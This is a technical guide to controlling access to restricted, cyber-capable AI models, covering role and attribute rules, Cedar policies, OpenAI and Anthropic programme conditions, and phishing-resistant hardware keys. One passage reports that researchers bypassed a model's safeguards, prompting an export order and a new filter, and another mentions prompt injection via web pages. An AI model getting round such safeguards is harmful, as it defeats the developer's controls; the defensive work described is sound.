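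Whether the company can keep administrators and testers apart therefore depends on the product. In Claude Enterprise, cyber grants reach only people on custom roles, so someone with the built-in Owner role does not get relaxed safeguards. A newer option, Owner access, weakens this separation by letting a custom role carry an Owner's administrative powers, so one person could have both those powers and a cyber grant. In Claude Console, the company can't separate the two groups, because Anthropic automatically makes every organisation administrator an administrator of every workspace, including the testers'.

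Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* tells companies to create the roles, fill the groups and move people onto custom roles before enabling a feature for the organisation. If they enable the feature first, people who shouldn't have it may be able to use it until the roles are ready. A new role also gives access to every model the organisation has enabled unless someone narrows the list, so the company should set the allowed models for each new role.

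### How roles add up in ChatGPT Enterprise

A role in ChatGPT Enterprise can set most permissions to On, Off or Default, which means that the role follows the workspace setting. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary roles add up. Provided the member's plan and seat include the feature, the rule is:

access ⇔ at least one of the member's roles is On, or at least one is Default while the workspace setting is On

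"Off" in one role therefore means only that this role does not grant the permission. Another role can still grant it, just as in the formal model. If an owner turns a feature on for the workspace, every role left at Default starts to grant it, including roles created for unrelated purposes. The company should therefore turn both Daybreak tiers off in the workspace default before it turns them on for any role.

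For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. Suppose the company turned it on for its testers during an autumn trial. One tester has since moved to product management and now has three roles.

| Role | How she got it | Setting for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The group for all employees | Off |
| Product management | Her new team's group | Off |
| Model trial | The group for the autumn trial | On |

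She can still use the model. Two of her roles are set to Off, but the trial group's role grants access and nobody removed her from that group. If the trial role also turned on Daybreak Red, she keeps that too. Someone who looked only at her new team's role would conclude that she had no access.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes how to find the cause. In the Admin console, an administrator selects the workspace, opens Models and then Test, and searches for her by name. The result shows which models she can use and which workspace defaults, roles and permissions contribute to her access. In this case, it shows that the trial role grants her GPT-6.2 Astra.

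The administrator should then remove her from the trial group. Giving her a fourth role set to Off would do nothing, and setting the trial role to Off would also take the model away from the remaining testers. The change can take about five minutes, after which the administrator should run the test again. The tool checks one named person at a time, so it finds a forgotten permission only if somebody looks for it or the company tests access systematically.

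Lockdown Mode is an exception to the additive rule, and in the formal model it is a constraint. It limits features that connect to the web or outside services, so an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or file has fewer ways to get data out. In a company workspace, an administrator turns it on by assigning a member a special role, and its restrictions apply whatever the member's other roles grant. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, only removing the member from that role restores the blocked features.

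It would not have helped with the former tester, because it restricts network features such as live browsing and agent mode but not which model a user can choose. It also does not affect network access in Codex, the tool the company's testers use for their work.

Claude Enterprise also combines roles additively, within a limit set for the whole organisation. For example, no role can grant a model that the organisation has disabled. The "View effective role" option shows which role grants each feature, administrative permission and connector to an outside service. Anthropic does not list a models tab for this view, and cyber grants are set alongside models, so an auditor should check the roles themselves for model access and cyber grants.

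Because no role can remove access that another role grants, a company that wants to make an exception for some people has to keep them out of the group that grants the access. Anthropic teaches this with a fictional company called Pluto. Its payments engineers would have inherited the engineering group's broad access to outside services, so Pluto put them in a separate group with a narrower role.

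Under the additive rule, adding a role never takes away access someone already had, and an administrator can explain any permission by naming one role that grants it. If "Off" always took precedence, a single forgotten role could block a tester in the middle of an incident. But people usually complain when a forgotten role blocks them, while a role that grants too much can go unnoticed for years. For features as sensitive as the testers' tier, it would be safer for denials to take precedence. ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise don't offer such a rule, so companies that use them have to keep the groups that grant those features small and check them often.

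### Seat limits

Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. These are limits on membership of the kind that Sandhu and colleagues describe, but in Claude Console they cover more people than the testers. If T is the set of people added to the testers' workspaces and A is the set of organisation administrators, the limit for Red Team Access is:

|T ∪ A| ≤ 75

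Sandhu and colleagues asked whether a limit on the number of people in a role should count only those assigned directly or also those who inherit membership. Anthropic counts both, including administrators who inherit their access.

The example company is far below the limit, but a larger firm with 71 testers and 5 separate administrators would have 76 people, one over the limit. Every workspace would then lose its access under the programme, cutting off all 71 testers. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, access returns only when the organisation is back under the limit. With five administrators, a firm can have at most 70 testers, or 20 in Specialized Access.

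In the formal model, the system would refuse the 76th assignment and everyone else would carry on working. Claude Console lets the organisation exceed the limit and then withdraws access from everyone. Administrators count towards the limit, so a firm with 70 testers and 5 administrators could lose access by appointing a sixth administrator to help with billing, or to help during a break-in, when it needs its testers most. Administrators should check the seat count on the Console's programme page before they appoint anyone, and leave a few seats free.

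The limit also encourages firms to combine the two roles. An administrator who is also a tester presumably takes up one seat instead of two, so a firm with 71 testers and five administrators could get back under the limit by transferring one administrator's role to a tester. That would undo the separation of duties. It would be better to remove an administrator who doesn't need the role, because that frees a seat and leaves one fewer account that can change everyone's access.

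### What roles do badly

RBAC works best when a few stable jobs determine what people need. Sandhu and colleagues note that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, which are hard to manage. This is partly because the additive rule can express "or" but not "and". Suppose the company wants testers to use the restricted model only from a company laptop and only during an authorised test. It cannot combine three roles to do this, since any one of them would grant access by itself. It would need a role for each combination of conditions, and k yes-or-no conditions can have 2^k combinations. Four conditions could mean 16 roles for the testers alone. A rule that checks the conditions at each request avoids this.

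Exceptions also add to the number of groups. Anthropic advises that a company that wants to apply a setting to "everyone except contractors" probably needs another group. Each new group may be reasonable, but somebody has to keep its membership up to date.

Permissions that outlast a job are a more serious problem for restricted models. Ferraiolo and colleagues describe an administrator handling a job change by assigning the new role and removing the old one. If the administrator misses a step, the employee will ask for the new role but has little reason to ask anyone to remove the old one. Companies can reduce the problem by taking group membership from their identity provider, the central service that manages staff accounts. When someone changes jobs, an update there removes her from the old group in every connected product.

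That update doesn't cover roles assigned in other ways. ChatGPT Enterprise lets owners assign a role directly to a person where that option is available, and both products allow manually maintained groups. The autumn trial group was probably a manual group. The company should therefore give every manual group an owner and an end date, and avoid direct assignments for restricted tiers.

Access can also grow while everyone stays in the same job. A Claude Enterprise role set to "All capabilities" gains new features as Anthropic releases them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an owner can let a group's manager edit the roles assigned to it, and an edit to a shared role affects every other group that has it. A review therefore has to cover a role's permissions as well as its members, because checking the members alone will not reveal either change.

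Finally, permissions assigned by role don't depend on circumstances. A thief using a tester's stolen session at 3 a.m. has the same permissions as the tester at her desk during working hours.

Roles also cannot control the order in which things happen. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase request that must go through several steps before it becomes an order, and say that such sequences need other controls on top of RBAC. The example company has the same problem with its tests, which someone must authorise in advance. The tester role is active whether or not anyone has authorised a test, so the company needs a separate mechanism to withhold access until a second person approves.

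## Adding conditions on attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) lets the example company add conditions that it can't set through the tester role, such as requiring a company laptop and an approved test. The software checks each request against a rule about attributes, which are named values such as "team = testers" or "device = company laptop".

The standard description comes from Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, which NIST published as SP 800-162. In the terms used here, the decision is a function of four inputs:

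decision = f(subject, resource, action, environment)

- The subject is the person or program making the request. Its attributes might include a team, a nationality or a completed training course.
- The resource is what the subject wants to use, such as a model. One of its attributes could be the access tier it requires.
- The action is what the subject wants to do, such as send a prompt or change a setting.
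- The environment covers facts that belong to neither the subject nor the resource, such as the time or the current threat level.

A role can be an attribute, so Hu and colleagues treat role-based control as a special case of ABAC in which the rule uses only the role. A rule that uses more attributes can require several conditions to hold at once, which additive roles can't do.

Attributes can also reduce the number of settings to maintain. Suppose the company has four AI products with three access levels each, and five teams that need different permissions. If every combination needs its own role, administrators must maintain 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 roles. With ABAC, they maintain 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 attribute values. Adding a sixth team would require 12 more roles but only one more attribute value.

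This comparison makes ABAC look better than it is, because the 12 values have no effect until someone writes rules that use them. If the 60 combinations follow a pattern, one rule can cover them all, such as "each team may use every product up to the level set for that team". If they follow no pattern, someone has to decide as many as 60 cases separately under either method.

### Where the values come from

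Each attribute value needs a source that the company trusts for that kind of fact, which Hu and colleagues call an attribute authority. Human resources might supply a person's name and team, while the security department supplies their clearance. Nobody should be able to edit their own clearance. Users shouldn't be able to edit a resource's attributes either, since anyone who relabelled a restricted model as an ordinary one could use it. Software detects environment conditions when the request arrives, instead of getting them from an attribute authority, so the company has to protect the detection from tampering.

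Two organisations that share attributes also have to agree on what those attributes mean. A "tester" at the contractor's firm might check software for bugs and never attack anything. Hu and colleagues suggest recording facts about the attributes themselves, such as who issued a value and when someone last checked it. A rule could then accept a nationality taken from a passport but reject one the user typed into a form.

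### When rules conflict or a value is missing

One rule might permit testers to use a restricted model while another denies access to everyone outside the company network. Both rules apply to a tester working from home, so the company needs a further rule to settle the conflict. OASIS, a standards body, offers several in XACML, its language for access rules. Under deny-overrides, one denial outweighs any number of permits. Under permit-overrides, one permit outweighs any number of denials, much as one role set to "On" outweighs any number set to "Off" in ChatGPT Enterprise. Under first-applicable, the first rule that applies decides, so reordering the rules can change who gets access.

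Denials also take precedence in Cedar, an open-source policy language. According to its documentation, this is so that a reader can understand each denial without looking at any other rule, because no permit, including one written later, can override it.

Missing values cause subtler faults. The table compares five methods. In the third column, the software can't evaluate the deny rule because nobody supplied the value it needs. In the last column, the only rule is a permit rule, and the value it needs is missing.

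| Method | Permit and deny rules both apply | Permit rule applies, deny rule lacks a value | Only a permit rule, which lacks a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| XACML permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| XACML deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| XACML permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Cedar | Deny | Permit | Deny |

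"Indeterminate" means that the software could not reach a decision. The gateway in front of the model must then allow or refuse the request, and for a restricted model it should refuse. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, an indeterminate result takes precedence over a permit under deny-overrides, so deny-overrides is the only one of the five methods that doesn't let the request through in the third column. Deny-unless-permit is less strict than it sounds, because a single permit overrides every denial.

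One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example of the third column. A rule denied connections to an administrators' service unless they came through the administrators' network. For connections from anywhere else, the software left out the network field instead of setting it to false. The deny rule therefore produced an error, so Cedar skipped the rule and the connection went through.

Cedar's designers chose to skip faulty rules because adding one to an application with 100 working rules might otherwise make it refuse every request. Cedar reports the errors, so an application can still refuse a request that Cedar would allow. A photo-sharing site may reasonably prefer to keep accepting requests, but a company guarding a model that writes attack code should refuse the request and repair the rule.

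### Combining roles with attributes

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, describe three ways of combining roles with attributes. With dynamic roles, attributes determine which role a person has at a given moment, so someone might become a tester only during working hours. In an attribute-centric system, "tester" is one more attribute for the rules to check and carries no permissions of its own. In a role-centric system, roles carry permissions as usual, and attributes can only take permissions away. If P is the set of permissions from the user's active roles and R is the set that the attribute rules allow, then:

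available permissions = P ∩ R

The role-centric method suits restricted models best. An auditor can tell from the roles alone the most anyone could do, without evaluating the attribute rules. A mistake in an attribute rule can leave a tester with everything her role allows, but it can't give an accountant access to the testers' tier.

This reduces flexibility somewhat. According to Hu and colleagues, one of ABAC's main benefits is that a resource's owner can admit people he doesn't know if they have the right attributes. That helps a hospital share records with specialists elsewhere. In a trusted-access programme, however, the developer vets organisations specifically to avoid admitting unknown users.

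Combining roles with attribute rules also reduces how many of each are needed. Kuhn and colleagues consider a system with ten yes-or-no attributes, four of which rarely change and six of which change often. Using only roles, or only attribute rules, could require 2^10 = 1,024 of them. Using roles for the four stable attributes and rules for the other six requires at most 2^4 = 16 roles and 2^6 = 64 rules. In the example company, team and training could determine the role, while rules check the device, the network and whether someone has approved the test.

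An advantage of dynamic roles is that a company can add them to a role system it can't otherwise change. For example, a script could move people in and out of the testers' group in ChatGPT Enterprise, although each change might not take effect for several minutes.

### The rule for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI publishes its conditions for calling GPT-6 Cyber from software as a checklist. They can also be written as one rule, using these conditions:

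- O: OpenAI has approved the organisation for Daybreak Red.
- M: OpenAI has separately approved it for GPT-6 Cyber and verified its security setup.
- E: An owner of the API organisation has turned on Daybreak Red for a project other than the default one.
- K: The API key belongs to that project.
- I: The request comes from a network address on the agreed list.
- S: The request names `gpt-6-cyber` as the model and sets `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`.
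- Z: The project uses Zero Data Retention, a separate arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores.
- P: The project has Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI requires if Z is true.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

permit ⇔ O ∧ M ∧ E ∧ K ∧ I ∧ S ∧ (¬Z ∨ P)

Suppose the example company has both approvals and does not use Zero Data Retention. One tester runs a script on the company's testing server. Another tester works from home and runs a script copied from an existing script that calls GPT-6 Sol.

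| Condition | Testing server | Tester's home |
|---|---|---|
| O: approved for Red | True | True |
| M: approved for GPT-6 Cyber | True | True |
| E: Red on for the project | True | True |
| K: key from that project | True | True |
| I: address on the list | True | False |
| S: model and setting match | True | False, because the setting is still `daybreak_blue` |
| ¬Z ∨ P: data retention | True | True |
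| Result | Permit | Refuse |

The copied setting was correct for its original purpose. OpenAI tells customers to use `daybreak_blue` with GPT-6 Sol even if they have approval for Red. If the tester corrected only the setting, the request would still fail because of her home address, and she might wrongly conclude that the company had lost its approval. She should check every condition before trying again. She should also test with a direct request, because some Daybreak models don't appear in the API's model list.

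The rule doesn't check who is making the request, so anyone with the key passes if they send it from an address on the list. It doesn't check the target system either. OpenAI makes customers responsible for using the model only on systems they own or have permission to test.

### A self-hosted version

The example company might also run an open-weight model on its own servers, perhaps to analyse data from a break-in that it doesn't want to send to a developer. It would then have to build its own checks:

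1. The tester signs in, and the company's identity provider issues her an access token. The token states her user ID, her team and an expiry time, and carries the provider's cryptographic signature.
2. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry time before it considers any rule. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes the same order for a storage service, which answers a forged or expired token with error 401.
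3. The gateway adds facts that it has established itself, such as whether the request came from the company network.
4. A policy engine evaluates the rules.
5. The gateway forwards or refuses the request, and logs the decision with the user ID.

In Cedar, the rules could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal in Team::"testers",
    action == Action::"sendPrompt",
    resource == Model::"exploit-lab"
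)
when {
    context.project == "authorised-tests" &&
    context.cyberSetting == "red"
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"sendPrompt",
    resource == Model::"exploit-lab"
)
unless {
    context has fromCompanyNetwork &&
    context.fromCompanyNetwork
};
```

Cedar calls the subject the "principal", and the "context" holds the other facts about the request. A tester in the office who uses the right project and setting matches the permit rule but not the forbid rule, so Cedar allows her request. At home she matches both rules, and Cedar refuses the request. `has` makes the engine check that the network value exists before using it. If the gateway doesn't supply the value, the forbid rule still applies.

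The signature prevents a user from changing "accounts" to "testers" in her own token, because the altered token would fail the check in step 2. The context has no such protection, so if the gateway copied it from the user's message, she could write that she was on the company network. One Cloud Please gives a similar warning about applications that pass user-supplied data to the engine.

Companies can also apply such rules to AI agents. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, rules for an agent can refer to the caller's token and the parameters of the tool the agent requests.

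### The order barring foreign nationals

In June 2026 Anthropic had to restrict access by nationality, an attribute it couldn't check. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it received an export-control order to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

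Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A required value was therefore missing for almost every user. Treating the missing value as permission would have broken the order, so Anthropic treated it as a reason to refuse access, even to US citizens.

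Other information about users was a poor substitute. A network address in Texas shows roughly where a computer is, but the order also applied to foreigners in Texas. Anthropic could have asked users for their nationality, but it would have had no quick way to check their answers. A business customer's API key can also carry requests from hundreds of employees whom the developer has never identified.

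The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasoning, because it found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. That condition was easier to apply because Anthropic knew which organisations were its customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

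By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments. Neither the filter nor the commitments gave Anthropic a way to verify nationality, so a similar order could have the same result.

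The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises customers to consider whether they need their own controls on AI users' nationality. It warns that indirect use may count, for example when an internal tool automatically forwards a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. The example company could take the attribute from its personnel records, but would first need to know which attribute the law required. Hu and colleagues list nationality and "US Person status" separately, and a permanent resident with a foreign passport can be a US person under export law.

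Holding the attribute also creates a privacy risk. Hu and colleagues point out that a pattern of permitted and refused requests can reveal the attributes behind it. If only US nationals can open a certain model, a refused employee's colleagues may be able to guess his nationality. The company could reduce this risk by giving the gateway a yes or no instead of the passport details, and by restricting who can read the access log.

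### Audits, declared values and stale data

Critics of ABAC say its rules are hard to verify. Hu and colleagues warn that a company may have to simulate a request from every known user to find out who can use a resource. Kuhn and colleagues add that the rules may have to run in exactly the order the system uses, which can make it impossible to determine how much risk a particular job carries.

The problem is manageable in a company of 400 people. Four products with three access levels each make 4,800 possible requests, and six yes-or-no conditions raise the total to 307,200, which a computer can simulate quickly. In Cedar, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and AWS's *Cedar overview* says the language supports automated analysis. A large organisation whose departments each write their own rules has a harder task.

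Simulation shows what the rules do, but somebody still has to compare the results with what the company intended. One Cloud Please describes a rule meant to let owners open their files unless they were restricted. Because its author left out a pair of brackets, owners could open the restricted files too. In another example, a misspelt attribute name stopped an emergency account from logging in from anywhere except the main site. The engine evaluated that part of the rule only for logins from elsewhere, so nobody would have noticed the mistake until they needed the account.

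Some attributes are only declarations. A signature on a token shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it, but the statement can still be false. If a tester records that a client has authorised an attack, the identity provider can sign that record even if nobody asked the client. A company can limit the damage by using declared values only to reduce access. OpenAI's `access_programs.cyber` setting works this way. Anyone can put `daybreak_red` in a request, but it has no effect without the approvals. The setting helps prevent accidental use of relaxed safeguards, but it does not protect against a dishonest user whose organisation has those approvals.

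A value may also have been true when the software stored it and false by the time a rule uses it. Changes to Daybreak access for an API project can take up to 15 minutes to have an effect. Delays in a self-hosted system add up:

longest delay = time to update the identity provider + lifetime of the token + time the gateway keeps a stored copy

If these take 5, 60 and 10 minutes, a dismissed tester could keep her access for 75 minutes. Hu and colleagues accept stored values on a ship with a poor connection, because its crew hardly changes during a voyage. The example company's group of testers rarely changes either, but a newly dismissed tester may have a motive to do harm. The company should therefore be able to block a single user ID immediately with a rule at the gateway. It should never reuse that ID, because a new employee who receives an old ID can inherit the previous holder's permissions,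 as One Cloud Please notes.

In 2024 two US agencies, the NSA and CISA, advised organisations deploying AI systems to prefer ABAC to role-based control where feasible. Hu and colleagues, whose guide NIST last updated in 2019, warn that ABAC can cost more than it is worth and recommend starting with resources whose protection needs are already well documented. For the example company, that means adding conditions first to the testers' tier, which has only 12 users and is where a mistake could do the most harm. Ordinary use by the other staff can stay under roles alone.

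## Protecting accounts with hardware keys

Roles and attribute rules only help if the person who signs in as a tester really is the tester. A thief can sign in as her by phishing. He sends her a link to a copy of the company's sign-in page, where she types her password and a one-time code.

Phishing-resistant authentication cryptographically ties the proof of sign-in to the real site, so a fake site can't use it. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a method counts as phishing-resistant only if it protects users even when they notice nothing wrong. Passkeys, which are pairs of cryptographic keys that replace passwords, can meet this standard and can be stored on hardware keys.

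### Registration and sign-in

Passkeys use a set of standards called FIDO2, which includes WebAuthn for communication between a website and a browser, and CTAP for communication between the browser and a separate device. Suppose the tester registers a hardware key with the company's sign-in site, `login.firm.example`.

1. The site sends the browser its domain name and a challenge, which is a long random number.
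2. The browser checks that the domain name matches the page she has open, then passes the request to the device.
3. She touches the device and enters its PIN. The device creates a private key and a matching public key for this domain alone.
4. The private key stays inside the device. The site receives the public key and stores it with her account.

Signing in later works as follows:

1. The site sends a new challenge.
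2. The browser writes the challenge and the page's real address into a short record.
3. The device looks up the private key for that domain. The tester touches the device and enters her PIN.
4. The device produces a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

5. The site verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

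C is the browser's record, H is a hash function that reduces it to a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A is data from the device, including a fingerprint of the domain name and two flags, one for the touch and one for the PIN.

Because the challenge changes every time, an attacker can't reuse an old signature. The touch shows that somebody is physically present. The PIN (or, on some devices, a fingerprint) stops someone who steals the device from signing in. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* tells US agencies to count a passkey as only one factor if the PIN flag is missing. Stealing the site's database doesn't help an attacker either, since it holds only public keys.

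### Where a fake site fails

Suppose the attacker sets up `login-firm.example` and relays everything between the tester and the real site. If she types a six-digit one-time code into the fake page, the attacker's software enters it on the real site within seconds, and the real site signs the attacker in. The code contains no information about where she typed it, which is why NIST does not count any method that relies on typing in a code as phishing-resistant.

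If she uses a passkey, the attacker can try several things, and each fails at a different point:

- If his page asks for the passkey belonging to the real domain, the browser blocks the request because the page has a different domain.
- If his page asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device has none.
- If he persuades her to create a passkey on his page and forwards its signature, the real site rejects it. The signature comes from the wrong private key and contains the wrong domain.

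An attacker could still defeat a passkey if he obtained a fraudulent security certificate for the real domain and diverted a user's traffic to his server, because the browser would then accept his page as the real one. NIST therefore prefers channel binding, which ties the signature to one encrypted connection. US government smart cards use it. Passkeys do stop ordinary phishing from a similar-looking domain, and such a domain is much easier to get than a fraudulent certificate.

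The tester might also sign in on a laptop with a passkey on her phone, by scanning a QR code on the laptop's screen. An attacker could try to get into her account by sending her a QR code from his own sign-in attempt, so the phone and laptop must also exchange a short-range wireless signal. NIST limits the signal's range to 240 metres, the longest it expects from Bluetooth.

### How well keys have worked

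The best-known measurements come from a 2019 study by Google and academic researchers, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. It examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts and compared the extra checks that Google used when a sign-in looked suspicious. Google's summary gave these results:

| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
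|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Google found no successful targeted phishing against users who relied only on security keys. These users chose to use keys rather than being assigned them at random, so they may have been more careful in other ways. A count of zero is also weak evidence unless there were many attacks. If n attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 attacks. The design of WebAuthn is a better reason to trust keys than this result.

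The figures for codes may now be too favourable, because attackers no longer need much skill to relay a code automatically. OpenAI's announcements about hardware keys give no figures for hijacked accounts before or after the requirement, so it isn't clear how much difference the keys have made in its own programme.

### Synced and device-bound passkeys

A cloud service copies a synced passkey between a user's devices, so she can replace a lost phone without registering again. The passkey still won't work on a fake site, but anyone who takes over her cloud account, perhaps through a weak recovery process, may get the passkey too. Some services also let users share passkeys with other people.

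A device-bound passkey can't leave the device that created it, which might be a separate hardware key or a security chip built into a laptop. NIST requires passkeys to be device-bound at the highest of its three authentication assurance levels, which grade how confident a site can be that the user controls the authenticator registered to the account.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
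| Factors | One | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Optional | Site must offer it | Required |
| Private keys that can leave the device | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest time before signing in again | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest time without activity | No limit required | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

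Synced passkeys therefore reach level 2 at most. Even with a hardware key, a sign-in doesn't meet level 3 if the site accepts a touch without a PIN, password or biometric check, or keeps the user signed in for a week. Level 3 also requires the device to be validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic products.

A site can check two flags in a passkey's data, one showing whether a service can copy the passkey and the other showing whether a service has done so. The flags are only as reliable as the software or device that sets them. Hardware attestation is stronger evidence. The manufacturer installs an extra private key in each device, and during registration the device uses that key to sign a statement of its make and model. The site checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This shows what kind of device the user has registered, but it doesn't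 show who the user is, and a criminal can buy the same model.

NIST advises against requiring attestation on websites for the general public. Many consumer products don't support it, and people who can't register a passkey may fall back on text messages. That objection is weaker for a trusted-access programme, where a user without a suitable key loses the relaxed safeguards and can't get them through a weaker sign-in.

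### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI introduced stricter sign-in in April 2026 and changed the requirement twice before the autumn.

| Deadline in 2026 | Who had to comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Individuals using the most capable and permissive cyber models | Advanced Account Security, with software passkeys allowed |
| 1 September | All individual members | Advanced Account Security and a physical key |
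| 1 October | Individuals already in the programme | A paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a physical key |

Advanced Account Security is a setting on personal ChatGPT accounts that turns off passwords and emailed or texted codes. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced the June deadline. The September deadline was public by 13 July, when Mitchell's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (2026) reported that members who missed it would return to ordinary model access.

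OpenAI's help page still gave 1 September as the deadline in August, but its current instructions give existing members until 1 October. The key manufacturer Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect that day. OpenAI may have applied the requirement to new applicants in September and given existing members another month, but it has not said so.

A qualifying key must have current FIDO2 certification and hold a passkey that can't be copied off it. It must also provide attestation during registration, so the user has to agree if her browser asks whether to share the key's details with OpenAI. A passkey on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't count, even though NIST accepts a computer's built-in security chip at level 3. OpenAI also excludes two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. Applicants must finish this setup before starting identity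 verification.

Advanced Account Security requires at least two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a physical key. According to OpenAI, the other can be a synced passkey, which users can keep using to sign in. Someone who took over the cloud account that held the synced passkey might therefore get in without the physical key. A careful researcher would register two physical keys and remove any other passkeys.

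### What organisations must do

Advanced Account Security isn't available for company-managed accounts. In April, OpenAI said that organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication. The current onboarding guide requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red but doesn't specify how employees must authenticate.

Single sign-on is not phishing-resistant by itself. If the example company's identity provider accepts a password and a one-time code, an attacker can relay them and reach every connected service. OpenAI may therefore have only the company's assurance about the people using Red, even though it gets a signed statement from the hardware of a lone researcher, who can normally have only Daybreak Blue.

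Anthropic relies on self-attestation too. Organisations applying for Defense Access currently declare that they use multi-factor authentication, which can include one-time codes. From 15 December 2026 their authentication must be phishing-resistant, as the two higher tiers already require. Stricter rules for software, including an end to long-lived API keys, take effect the same day. Anthropic doesn't specify device-bound passkeys, so synced ones appear to be enough.

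| Route | What the developer requires | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual | At least one device-bound passkey on a physical key | Attestation from the key |
| OpenAI, organisation | Phishing-resistant single sign-on, under the April policy | The organisation's declaration |
| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December | Phishing-resistant sign-in | The organisation's declaration |
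| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant sign-in, with extra rules for devices | The organisation's declaration |

The example company can set a stricter rule than either developer does. It could give two hardware keys to each of the 12 testers and 5 administrators, and configure its identity provider to accept only those key models for their accounts. The administrators need hardware keys at least as much as the testers because they can change other people's access. The other 28 members of the security team could use synced passkeys on company devices because, according to NIST, device management can prevent employees from moving passkeys elsewhere.

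The keys are cheap compared with the rest of the programme. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported that ChatGPT users were offered a pair for $68, less than half the retail price. Pairs for 17 people would cost $1,156 at that price and more than twice as much at retail.

### Sessions stolen after sign-in

In a browser, the temporary secret that keeps the tester signed in is usually a session cookie. Malware on her laptop can copy the cookie to an attacker's computer. The site then treats the attacker's requests as hers, so he doesn't need her hardware key.

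Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen cookie. A thief who copies the cookie at a random point has half the session left on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day session but 6 hours for a 12-hour one. Logging out inactive users doesn't help much, because the thief can keep the session active. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, though OpenAI's document *Advanced Account Security* doesn't give their length. The feature also lets users see where their account is signed in and end those sessions. Logging out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI, so a thief may have time to finish what he is doing.

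He might also try to keep his access by adding his own passkey to the account. Under NIST's rules, a site must not let him do this with the cookie alone. If the account and the new passkey are both at level 3, he would first need to authenticate at level 3 with the tester's existing key. The site must also notify the tester through a separate channel.

A newer technology, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties the session itself to one computer. Google proposed it as a web standard in 2024. It works like this:

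1. After sign-in, the browser creates another key pair and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip.
2. The site stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
3. Before the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge with the private key, and the site issues a fresh cookie.

A thief who copies a cookie that lasts ten minutes has five minutes on average to use it, and he can't renew it from another computer. Malware that stays on the tester's laptop can still send requests from that laptop.

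Google tested device-bound sessions with business customers in 2025 and released them in Chrome for Windows in 2026. Each website also has to add support on its own servers. OpenAI lists shorter sessions, but not device-bound ones, among the protections in Advanced Account Security. A company that uses single sign-on has at least two sessions to protect, one with its identity provider and another with the AI product. Binding the identity provider's session to a laptop doesn't stop an attacker from using a cookie stolen from the AI product's session.

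### Malware, fallbacks and recovery

Although malware can't copy the private key out of a hardware key or press its button, it can wait until the tester signs in and then send its own requests through her browser. It can also start its own sign-in when she expects to touch the key for another reason. Most keys have no screen, so she can't see what she is approving. Some of Anthropic's other requirements address this better than a key does. Red Team Access requires devices that the organisation controls, and Specialized Access adds protection against malware.

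A small key that stays in a laptop's port, like one of the two in the ChatGPT bundle, can be stolen along with the laptop. Only the PIN or fingerprint check would then stop the thief from using it. The tester should keep her spare key away from the laptop.

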